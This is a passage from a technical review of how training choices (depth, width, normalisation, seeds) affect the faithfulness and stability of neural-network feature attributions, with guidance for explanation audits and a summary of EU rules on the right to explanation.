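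*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) found similar differences between methods when it tracked how explanations changed as pretrained image networks were fine-tuned. All the networks separated the classes almost perfectly, but which architecture looked most stable depended on the attribution method. The paper argues that anyone who calls a model's explanations stable should either check several methods or name the one used. Claims about how strongly a setting affects a model's explanations need the same caution.

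Jia and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to have better explanations, and ChaosMining found a similar link in data where the correct attributions were known. These findings are compatible with a shortfall that grows with accuracy, because the quality of an explanation differs from how closely it follows the prediction when settings change. As a network improves, its saliency maps can pick out the object in the image better while also varying more between training recipes.

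*Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations* (2024) looks for the training examples that most influenced an explanation, such as outliers or maliciously planted examples. The 30,000 networks differed in how much of the training data they saw, but the analysis of settings doesn't identify which examples influenced the explanations.

Karimi and colleagues also proposed extending their approach to methods that score training examples instead of input features. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that most such methods were sensitive to at least some of their own settings, and that the best values differed between datasets and models. The number of training epochs also mattered. Five worked best for an MLP on MNIST but did poorly for a ResNet on a two-class version of CIFAR. Training for longer sometimes made the scores worse, and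 the paper doesn't explain why.

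## Depth, width and normalisation in ImageNet networks

The findings on depth and width so far come mostly from small networks. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) compares attributions across much larger ImageNet classifiers, with up to 152 layers. It measures fidelity, not feature recovery.

### Scoring attributions by deleting patches

A common test of fidelity deletes pixels in the order of their attribution scores and records how fast the network's output falls. But a photograph with most of its pixels missing looks unlike the training data, so the output may fall just because the image looks strange. The speed of the fall also depends on how confident the network generally is, which makes it hard to compare networks. Hesse and colleagues designed a score to avoid both problems:

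1. Divide the image into 16 equal patches.
2. Replace one patch with zeros (the average colour, after preprocessing) and record the drop in the logit of the correct class. The logit is the class's raw score, before the network converts the scores into probabilities. Do this for each patch in turn.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the pixels in each patch.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums.
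5. Average this correlation over all the images in ImageNet's evaluation set.

For example, suppose an image has only four patches and the logit for "dog" is 10 when the image is intact.

| Deleted patch | Logit | Drop | Rank of drop | Attribution sum | Rank of sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Dog's body | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Grass | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
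| Cat's tail | 10.5 | −0.5 | 4 | −0.6 | 4 |

The ranks differ by one place for the body and the grass, so the sum of the squared differences is 2. The rank correlation for n patches is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

A network with logits twice as large would have drops twice as large, but the ranks and the score would stay the same.

If the pixel attributions within each patch all have the same sign, taking their absolute values moves the cat's tail up to second place and lowers the correlation to 0.2.

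Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned each network for 30 epochs so that missing patches would no longer be unusual inputs. Half of the training images had one patch deleted at random, so the position of the missing patch carried no information about the class. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images changed little, from 76.1% to 76.9%, while its accuracy with the most damaging patch deleted from each image rose from 41.9% to 54.0%.

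Fine-tuning also changed which attribution method scored highest. Grad-CAM led without fine-tuning, scoring 0.342 against 0.261 for a version of Integrated Gradients. After fine-tuning, Integrated Gradients led with 0.255 and Grad-CAM fell to 0.236.

The choice of replacement for the deleted patch mattered little. When random values were used instead of zeros, the ranking of the methods correlated at 0.99 with the original ranking, and when a blurred image was used, it correlated at 0.96. By contrast, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that a standard deletion test depended too heavily on the choice of replacement to be reliable, both for a ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer. The results probably differ partly because Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned the network for each kind of replacement.

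### What a score of 0.25 means

The table gives the scores of some attribution methods on ResNet-50, and of two networks that come with their own explanations.

| Method or network | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.070 |
| Saliency | 0.127 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.255 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.314 |
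| BagNet-33 | 0.797 |

Even the best general-purpose method therefore reached only about 0.25. However, a method can find the most important patches and still get a low score. Suppose two of the 16 patches matter a lot and deleting any of the other 14 has a tiny effect. An attribution that ranks the two important patches correctly and the rest at random has an expected correlation of only 0.33.

BagNet-33 does so well largely because it scores many small windows of 33 × 33 pixels separately and averages the results. Deleting a patch therefore removes the evidence from the windows inside it and leaves most of the other evidence unchanged, so a list of contributions describes the network almost exactly. Its accuracy after fine-tuning was 68.4%, more than eight percentage points below ResNet-50's.

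An ordinary network can combine patches in ways that such a list can't capture. If a photograph shows two dogs and the logit depends on whichever dog is clearer, deleting either dog alone may have little effect, but deleting both would change the prediction. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one patch at a time treats the patches as independent, but argue that any explanation simpler than the network must make some approximation of this kind.

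### Deeper and wider networks

Hesse and colleagues compared ResNets with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers. For most attribution methods, the score fell as depth increased, and the same happened with the older VGG networks. The score also fell for almost every method when they replaced ResNet-50 with a wider version.

These scores appear in plots, but the accuracies are given as exact numbers and suggest a possible reason for the decline. The table shows how much accuracy each fine-tuned network loses when the most damaging patch is missing.

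| Network | Accuracy | With worst patch deleted | Loss | Score relative to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.55% | 43.42% | 27.13 | Higher |
| ResNet-50 | 76.92% | 53.97% | 22.95 | – |
| ResNet-101 | 77.90% | 55.90% | 22.00 | Lower |
| ResNet-152 | 78.78% | 57.52% | 21.26 | Lower still |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.47% | 57.68% | 20.79 | Lower |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 75.14% | 49.34% | 25.80 | Higher |
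| The same, also without biases | 73.28% | 48.05% | 25.23 | Higher still |
| VGG-16 | 72.07% | 46.31% | 25.76 | Higher |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 82.74% | 64.55% | 18.19 | Lower |

Except for BagNet-33, which loses only 13.16 points, every network that loses more accuracy than ResNet-50 has a higher score, and every network that loses less has a lower one. B-cos ResNet-50, which loses 37.55 points, fits this pattern.

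Deeper and wider networks may therefore spread their evidence over more patches, so no single deletion does much damage. The ranking of the drops would then depend on small differences and on interactions between patches, which are hard for any attribution method to match. If so, the lower scores mean that a list of patch scores describes these networks less well, but not necessarily that the attributions miss the main object more often. The pattern could also arise because accurate networks are more confident and so survive small drops. Deleting pairs of patches would help distinguish these explanations, because a network with redundant evidence should react much more strongly to losing both copies than to losing one.

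Hesse and colleagues used one pretrained ResNet for each depth. They repeated the fine-tuning with different seeds, and the rankings of the methods correlated at 0.996 or more. But all the repeats started from the same pretrained weights, so they don't show how much the score would vary between networks trained from scratch. The depth result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the score fell steadily over four depths and also fell with depth in the VGG networks. The width result is based on only one pair of networks.

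### Batch normalisation, biases and softmax

Removing batch normalisation from ResNet-50 raised the score for every method tested. Removing the remaining biases, the constants that units add to their weighted sums, raised it further for almost every method. VGG-16 gave similar results.

The two changes are related. After training, batch normalisation transforms each activation h using a fixed mean μ, a fixed standard deviation σ and two learned numbers, γ and β:

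γ(h − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ)h + (β − γμ/σ)

The last bracket is a constant, so batch normalisation adds a bias of its own.

A ReLU network without any such constants has a useful property: doubling the input doubles every logit. More generally, F(αx) = αF(x) for any positive α. Differentiating both sides with respect to α and setting α to 1 gives

F(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

The products of each input and its gradient therefore add up to the output. The gradient is also constant along the line from zero to x, so these products equal the Integrated Gradients scores with a zero baseline. With a bias, the sum can differ from the output. If F(x) = ReLU(x − 1) and x = 2, the output is 1, but the gradient times the input is 2.

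This makes it plausible that removing biases helps gradient-based methods, but it doesn't guarantee a higher score, because deleting one patch changes the image differently from fading the whole image to zero. Hesse and colleagues suggest that removing batch normalisation helps either because it also removes some biases or because the normalisation itself does harm. A ResNet without normalisation also needs a different initialisation, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the normalisation layers.

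Batch normalisation had done badly in an earlier test of a different kind. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the concepts, such as lamps or bicycle wheels, that individual hidden units detected. Adding batch normalisation to a network that classified scenes raised its accuracy from about 50.0% to 50.5% but substantially reduced the number of concepts detected. They suggest that normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the representation, which mixes concepts across units. When they randomly rotated a trained layer and adjusted the next layer to compensate, the outputs stayed the same but the number of concepts fell by 80%.

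Such a rotation can't explain the result on attributions, because it would leave saliency and Integrated Gradients scores unchanged. The two studies also have opposing results on network size. Bau and colleagues found more concepts in deeper architectures, and in a network with three times as many units in its last convolutional layer. A network can therefore have more interpretable units but less faithful attributions.

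The last comparison concerns softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. Attributions for the probability scored lower than attributions for the logit with almost every method. Part of this difference may arise because the score measures drops in the logit. Suppose a patch of fur adds 2 to the logits of both "cat" and "lynx", the only two classes. Deleting it lowers the cat logit by 2 but leaves the probability of "cat" unchanged. An attribution of zero would be correct for the probability but would count as an error under this score.

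### Why depth helped the small networks

In the MLP experiments by Shi and colleagues, deeper networks had better attributions and wider ones had worse. The ImageNet results agree on width but not on depth. Even on width, the results differ in accuracy. The wide MLPs predicted worse than the narrow ones, whereas the wide ResNet-50 predicted better than the standard one and still had a lower attribution score. Fitting noise at the expense of accuracy might therefore explain the result for the MLPs, but it can't explain the result for ResNet-50.

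Depth can affect recovery and fidelity differently, which helps explain the conflicting results. A deeper network can use better features, which raises FPrec, while combining them in ways that are harder to describe, which lowers the deletion score.

Results for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which appear in both studies, support this. On ImageNet, the deeper ResNet-50's attributions were less faithful than ResNet-18's, but in the ChaosMining image experiments they were better at locating objects on flower backgrounds, both at random positions and in the centre. The table gives the results for random positions.

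| Network | Accuracy | Saliency | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.6% | 0.637 | 0.509 | 0.514 | 0.381 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.1% | 0.675 | 0.565 | 0.613 | 0.417 |

On backgrounds of random noise, however, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients did worse in the deeper network, as they had with centred objects.

The depths differ too, since the MLP sweep started from a depth of 3 and the shallowest ResNet has 18 layers. Adding depth could improve fidelity at first, by letting a network learn the task, and reduce it in deeper networks, as the theory of gradient noise would suggest. To check this, one could train MLPs of many depths on the ChaosMining formulas and compute both FPrec and a deletion score for each. Zero is an ordinary value for those inputs, so the networks probably wouldn't need fine-tuning. The test would have to leave out feature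 ablation, since it would match the deletions by definition.

### Whether more accurate models have better attributions

Hesse and colleagues plotted each network's best score against its accuracy and found that more accurate networks tended to have lower scores. They describe this as the first large-scale confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. *Improving Explanations* (2026) summarises the opposing view that the trade-off makes sense in theory but seldom appears in practice, largely because researchers lack an objective measure of interpretability.

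The size of the trade-off depends on the change. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 lowers accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, while removing batch normalisation and biases lowers it by 3.6. B-cos ResNet-50, whose units respond strongly only to inputs that closely match their weights, is 1.1 points less accurate than ResNet-50 but raises the best score from 0.255 to 0.314. For the same gain in accuracy, extra depth lowered the score more than extra width did.

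This is compatible with the positive link in the MLP experiments. Those networks could gain accuracy by relying less on irrelevant inputs, whereas an ImageNet classifier that gains accuracy by combining evidence in more complicated ways becomes harder to summarise with one number per patch.

A third study found little connection in either direction. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, explained logistic regressions and two kinds of tree-based model on 32 datasets. They grouped the models by F1 score, a performance measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. One of their fidelity measures, the Faithfulness Estimate, compares each feature's attribution with the change in prediction when that feature changes, and runs from −1 to 1. The table shows its average in the groups with the lowest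 and highest F1 scores, for cases that all the models classified correctly.

| F1 score | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–55% | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 95–100% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.91 |

Fidelity was higher in the top group for LIME, lower for Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model) and almost unchanged for ablation. The groups in between followed no steady trend. Pereira and colleagues conclude that dataset complexity matters more than predictive performance.

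The groups contain different datasets, though, so a high F1 score may only mean that the task was easy. The study therefore doesn't show what happens to attributions when a developer improves a model on the same data. The number of features may also matter because Kernel SHAP and LIME each fitted a linear model to only 200 altered copies of a case. One dataset had 1,776 features, and 200 samples can't determine that many scores, however simple the model being explained is.

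Ablation scores high mostly because the measure changes features in much the same way as ablation does. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out more generally, when measures rank explanations differently, the choice of measure partly decides which counts as more faithful. The Faithfulness Estimate also changed sign between image architectures in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), so a claim about accuracy and fidelity would be weak if it relied on this measure alone.

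### Visual prominence

Attributions can also highlight the right object for the wrong reason. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 images. In the first, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the images of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks.

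The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance that a network scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, was 0.92 on similar test images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both kinds of test image.

With all five attribution methods, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance in every group of networks, including those trained without watermarks. If attributions mainly reflected what a network had learned, the area should have received much more importance in the first group than in the others. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in the area's relative importance. In a comparison of the first two groups, only 2–3% was explained by whether the watermark had been informative in training.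 A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, also highlighted the watermark.

Some of this follows from how the methods work. For example, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline tends to give brighter pixels larger scores. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that larger numbers meant darker pixels, the networks predicted about as well as before, but the watermark lowered the area's importance under several methods. These included Integrated Gradients for the networks trained with watermarks.

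High attribution scores for an uninformative watermark can be faithful. Suppose one pixel contains the animal plus the watermark, and another contains only the watermark. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the animal, so a good network should use both pixels, although the second is unrelated to the label. This can't explain the high scores in the networks trained without watermarks, because nothing in their training required the subtraction. Clark and colleagues also discarded the sign of the attributions, which may have hidden a difference between using the watermark as evidence for "dog" and subtracting it.

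The study used one type of network and didn't vary its training settings, so it doesn't show whether depth or normalisation changes the effect. It does give reason to trust image benchmarks less when the correct object also stands out from its background, because an attribution method may highlight the object without reflecting what the network learned. The MLP experiments avoid this problem because every input comes from the same distribution, which makes the predictive features no more prominent than the irrelevant ones.

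## What the sensitivity means for explanation audits

In an explanation audit, the auditor samples a model's decisions, obtains attributions for them and draws a finding from them, for example that a bank's credit model relies on age. Since width, dropout, the optimiser and even the seed can change the attributions, the finding may depend on choices that the auditor never sees.

A credit case from Austria involved a simple check of this kind. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had automatically rated her as unable to pay even 10 euros a month. When she asked for an explanation, the company's information suggested that her credit standing was very good. According to the 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose. The expert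 listed the personal data used, the formula, the customer's value on each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert said the company should also provide scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

The expert's list would show whether the explanation matched the score the company had used, but audits of neural networks often aim to show more.

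### The premises of an audit

An auditor who moves from attributions to a claim about the world relies on three premises:

- Fidelity: the attribution correctly describes what the model responds to.
- Learning: the model learned the task's real dependencies.
- Recurrence: an equally reasonable training run would have given the same answer.

| Claim | Fidelity | Learning | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
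| This model uses age | Needed | – | – |
| Networks trained with this recipe use age | Needed | – | Needed |
| Paying off debt will still help this applicant after the next retraining | Needed | – | Needed |
| Age drives default | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Fidelity and learning would be enough to establish that age drives default, even if other networks ranked the features differently. But with real data, nobody can check directly whether a network learned the true dependencies. If an equally accurate network ranks debt first, the auditor has no good reason to trust the ranking that puts age first. Recurrence is therefore evidence of learning, though not proof, because a training recipe can produce the same error every time. Even all three premises don't show that age causes default, since age may stand in for something the bank didn't measure.

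The choice of model can determine whether a fairness audit flags a problem. Thackshanaramana compared explanations for 200 people in a census dataset for whom a tree ensemble and a logistic regression made the same income predictions. Sex was among the top three features for the logistic regression but not for the tree ensemble, so an auditor would flag the first model and clear the second. Both findings may be correct for their respective models, but the tree ensemble could still be using sex indirectly. Marital status and relationship ranked highly for it, and the relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife".

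An explanation can be faithful to its model even if retraining the model changes which features rank highest. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained models on 5,964 shipments of medical supplies to predict whether each went by air or by land and sea. They used SHAP to explain twenty training runs of each model and compared the five highest-ranked of the 47 inputs across runs. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists that share three of their five features score 0.43. The average overlap was 0.80 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.38 for the baseline MLP.

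Replacing the five top-ranked inputs with their averages changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average across the models, compared with 4.7 points for five random inputs. The attributions identified inputs that the models used, but retraining the MLP often produced a model that used different ones. Each run also had a new split of the data, so the seed may not be the only cause. If the baseline is the smallest MLP, with two hidden units, some of the variation probably comes from failed training, because that network occasionally converged to a poor solution.

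Attributions also varied with the size of the network. In the MLPs with one hidden layer of two or eight units, much of the attribution went to the destination country. In the MLP with three layers of 64 units, it was concentrated on the quantity, price, weight and value of the goods. The three networks' average accuracies were 83.3%, 84.4% and 85.0% respectively. An auditor who asked whether the model relied mainly on destination would therefore have reached different conclusions about networks that performed almost equally well. Width and depth changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

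### Whether other training runs are beside the point

A bank might object that the audit concerns only the network it deployed, because that network rejected the applicant. The objection is right for the claim "this model uses age". The Austrian customer, for example, would have learned nothing about her own score from a different scoring formula.

But the bank chooses the settings and the seed. Suppose age is among the top five inputs in 80% of training runs. If the bank trains ten networks, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that age is missing from the top five in at least one, and the bank can deploy that one. If the attributions are faithful, this may be a real improvement, because that network relies less on age. Otherwise, the network may still rely on age in a way the attributions don't show. For instance, if a network's output is flat around most applicants, its saliency for age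 is low there however much age contributed to the output.

The bank will also retrain the network. In the example, age has an 80% chance of returning to the top five in the next version, so auditors can learn little about the new network from an audit of the old one. *Delta-Audit* (2025) proposes comparing the versions by subtracting the old model's attributions from the new model's for the same case. If an update lowered debt's score from 0.5 to 0.2 and raised age's from 0.1 to 0.4, the differences of −0.3 and 0.3 would show that the new model relies less on debt and more on age for this applicant.

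Finally, the review of business research showed that people often treat attributions as facts about customers or markets. An auditor who has examined one network can prevent this by writing about what "the network deployed in March" relies on instead of what "default depends on".

### Checks that involve training

Recording the settings and seeds takes very little effort. A useful record also includes the data version, the stopping point, the software, the number of networks trained and the reason for choosing the deployed one. With these, an auditor can retrain a close copy, though some hardware gives slightly different results even with the same seed. The record makes the other checks possible and a search for a convenient network harder to conceal, but it doesn't test any premise by itself.

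An auditor can test whether a training recipe produces attributions to noise by retraining a copy of the model with irrelevant inputs added. Suppose the auditor adds 19 copies of the age column, each shuffled among the applicants so that it carries no information. If age were unrelated to default and to all the other inputs, it would be like one more shuffled column and would have a 1 in 20 chance of outranking all 19. So if age does outrank them all, noise is an unlikely explanation for its rank.

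This check has two weaknesses. Shuffling age also breaks its link with income, so age may rank above its shuffled copies only because it is a proxy for income. The extra columns also nearly double the bank's twenty inputs, and MLPs handle irrelevant inputs poorly, so a network trained with them may perform worse than the deployed one. Adding only five columns would disturb the network less, but age would then rank first by chance one time in six.

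The auditor can also keep the real inputs and replace the real outcome with one calculated from a known formula, then train a network on this outcome with the bank's recipe and compute FPrec. This tests learning more directly than shuffled columns do, and it preserves the correlations between real inputs. The result is less relevant if the formula is unrealistic, so the auditor should try several formulas, including some with weak effects and interactions.

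To test whether a finding recurs, the auditor retrains the network with different seeds and combinations of settings. Drawing all the settings at random for each run is better than changing one at a time, because settings can interact. Deciding which settings are reasonable is the difficult part. A bank could make its finding look stable by allowing only a narrow range, while a hostile auditor could make it look unstable by including combinations that nobody would use. The two sides can reduce this problem by agreeing on the ranges and a minimum accuracy before anyone sees the attributions.

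For small networks, computing attributions may take more computation than training. Balfaqih and Arief needed 10,000 model evaluations to explain one shipment. Explaining 100 shipments per run, for six models with twenty runs each, took 120 million evaluations, and they left the other eighty training runs unexplained to save computation. Retraining a very large model twenty times may require too much computation. A smaller version would require less, but its attributions may differ from the large model's, as attributions differed among the freight networks.

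Developers often train several candidate models before choosing one, and saving them allows a partial test of this sensitivity without training more models. Thackshanaramana proposes a score for this purpose, the average rank correlation between the attributions of every pair of models that agree on a case. Under this proposal, no single explanation should count as definitive when the score is below 0.5. The attributions for one defendant in a criminal justice dataset scored 0.38, with the tree ensemble ranking prior convictions first and the logistic regression ranking age first. The threshold comes from the paper's own models and may not suit other settings.

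### How often a finding recurs

Twenty identical results are weaker evidence than they may seem. Suppose age ranks first in all 20 retrained networks, and let p be the true share of training runs in which it doesn't. The chance of seeing no exceptions in 20 independent runs is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

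The true rate of exceptions could therefore still be about 14%, or one run in seven.

| Runs in which age ranks first | 95% upper bound on the rate of exceptions |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 26% |
| 20 of 20 | 14% |
| 19 of 20 | 22% |
| 59 of 59 | 5% |
| 299 of 299 | 1% |

The bound applies only to the kind of variation that the auditor tested. Twenty networks that differ only in their seed don't show how another dropout rate or new training applicants would affect the ranking. If the twenty runs instead cover four combinations of settings with five seeds each, and the settings alone determine which input ranks first, the runs amount to only four independent observations and the upper bound rises to 53%.

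"Age ranked first in 17 of 20 networks" is more informative than "age is the main factor", especially when reported with the ranges of settings. Auditors should also be able to report that the evidence is inconclusive. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026), which studies repeated audits of changing models, counts correct, incorrect and inconclusive verdicts separately, because a procedure can reach more conclusions and also make more errors.

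An auditor can't reuse a recurrence rate from another dataset either. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) ranked features over 100 random splits of three education datasets, using linear models and random forests. The rankings were stable on one dataset and more variable on the other two.

### Settings of the attribution method

Attribution methods have settings of their own, which can change the scores even when the network stays the same. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested seven methods on 1,735 photographs and four image classifiers, two of them adversarially trained. LIME's explanations changed with the random seed. Another method slides a grey or black patch over the image and records how the prediction changes, and its results depended heavily on the patch size. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels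 produced a blank map because none covered enough of the ball to affect the prediction.

Small changes in the scores can also matter more than they appear to. Changing the patch size by one pixel left the maps almost identical, but the measure of how well they located the object varied by about 10% of its average.

Averages over a dataset can conceal this sensitivity. If a new seed randomly shifts the quality score of each explanation by about 0.1, it shifts the average over 1,735 images by only 0.1/√1,735, or about 0.002. The method would then look stable in a benchmark, although each person could have received quite a different explanation. The effects of other settings don't average out so well. Changing the number of image segments LIME uses moved one average quality score 130 times as much as changing its seed did.

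An attribution method's settings can hide the effects of training. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of noisy copies of the input that SmoothGrad averages over, its maps for an ordinary ResNet became up to 40% more similar to the plain gradient maps for an adversarially trained one. An auditor who used heavy smoothing might therefore overlook a difference between two training recipes. The maps for adversarially trained networks were also less sensitive to settings for some methods, including SmoothGrad, but not consistently for LIME or the sliding patch.

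The table gives figures for the earlier example of fine-tuned image networks. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) measured how much the highlighted areas of chest X-rays overlapped before and after fine-tuning.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
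| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

A developer who wanted to sell InceptionV3 could report only the LayerCAM result and call the model the most stable of the three. Elangovan and Ting therefore want regulatory submissions to name the attribution method. Agreeing on the method and its settings before the audit would also limit selective reporting.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) records perfect stability for deterministic versions of SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, but "stability" here means only that repeating the same computation on the same model gives the same top features. That rules out random sampling as a source of variation, but any deterministic method would be perfectly stable in this sense, including one whose scores change completely after retraining.

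Methods that do use sampling need to be checked on the network being explained. Balfaqih and Arief validated Kernel SHAP on logistic regression, where it matched the exact scores almost perfectly. But a linear model is the easiest case for Kernel SHAP, which itself fits a linear model, so the match doesn't show that 400 sampled feature combinations were enough for an MLP with interactions. Recomputing the scores for one fixed MLP with different samples would show how much of the disagreement between training runs was sampling noise.

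### What an auditor without training access can do

An auditor who can only submit cases and read the outputs can still test an explanation's fidelity. The freight study's deletion test replaces the top-ranked inputs with their averages and compares the change in predictions with the change from replacing random inputs. Averages are unrealistic for yes-or-no inputs, so Balfaqih and Arief also tried values drawn from the training data. The results were similar, with predictions changing by 19.3 percentage points for top-ranked inputs and 5.9 for random ones. An auditor with access to the weights can also compute saliency and Integrated Gradients.

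An auditor may not need an attribution to check whether a model uses a single input, such as age. If changing only an applicant's age changes the score, the model uses age. Showing that the model doesn't use age is much harder. The auditor has to test many different applicants, because age might matter only in combination with, say, a short employment history. The model might also use age indirectly through years of employment.

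Fidelity should hold for each group of people as well as on average. Subhash and colleagues call this homogeneity and point out that explanations that are more accurate for some groups than others can themselves be unfair. To check for it, an auditor can run the deletion test separately for young and old applicants.

Recurrence is difficult for an outside auditor to test. Past versions of the model can help if the bank kept them, but their data and settings probably differed too. Even under ideal assumptions, four versions that agree leave the upper bound at 53%. Without past versions, the auditor can ask how many networks the bank trained and why it chose this one, and should limit the findings to the deployed model.

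### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much different data would have changed her result, which is close to what feature ablation measures.

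This duty concerns the model that made the decision, so it depends on fidelity but not on learning or recurrence. The judgment doesn't require another model to give the same explanation. If anything, the duty conflicts with Thackshanaramana's suggestion to send low-agreement cases to human review instead of giving any model's explanation. The applicant is entitled to know how the bank's model reached its decision, even if other models would have reached it differently. A bank that retrains often would be wise to keep old versions, since it may have to explain a decision after replacing the model that made it.

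Companies can't refuse disclosure outright by claiming a trade secret. They must give the protected information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case. An auditor working for either might obtain a formula or training record that the applicant never sees.

The GDPR may change. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that in October 2026 EU governments agreed on their position on a package of amendments and were about to start negotiating with the European Parliament. The original proposal would have weakened the article on automated decisions, but according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early draft of the governments' text dropped that change.

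Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring. People significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention attributions, retraining or stability. The Act's 2024 text also requires high-risk systems to be consistently accurate and robust, but this applies to their performance, not their explanations.

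It is less clear when people can use this right. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, which now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 wasn't postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so its effect before then is open to dispute.

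Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and have a later deadline. The provision doesn't specify whether retraining with a new seed, width or optimiser counts as a significant design change.

The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office demand access to systems, order companies to keep documents, and appoint outside auditors. These powers mainly cover systems built on a company's own general-purpose models and systems within very large online platforms, so they wouldn't normally apply to a bank's small credit network.

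In medicine, Elangovan and Ting describe 2025 work at the US Food and Drug Administration that treats consistency under small input changes as a requirement for explanations. This requirement is closer to a stability test, but a network could meet it and still give different attributions after retraining.
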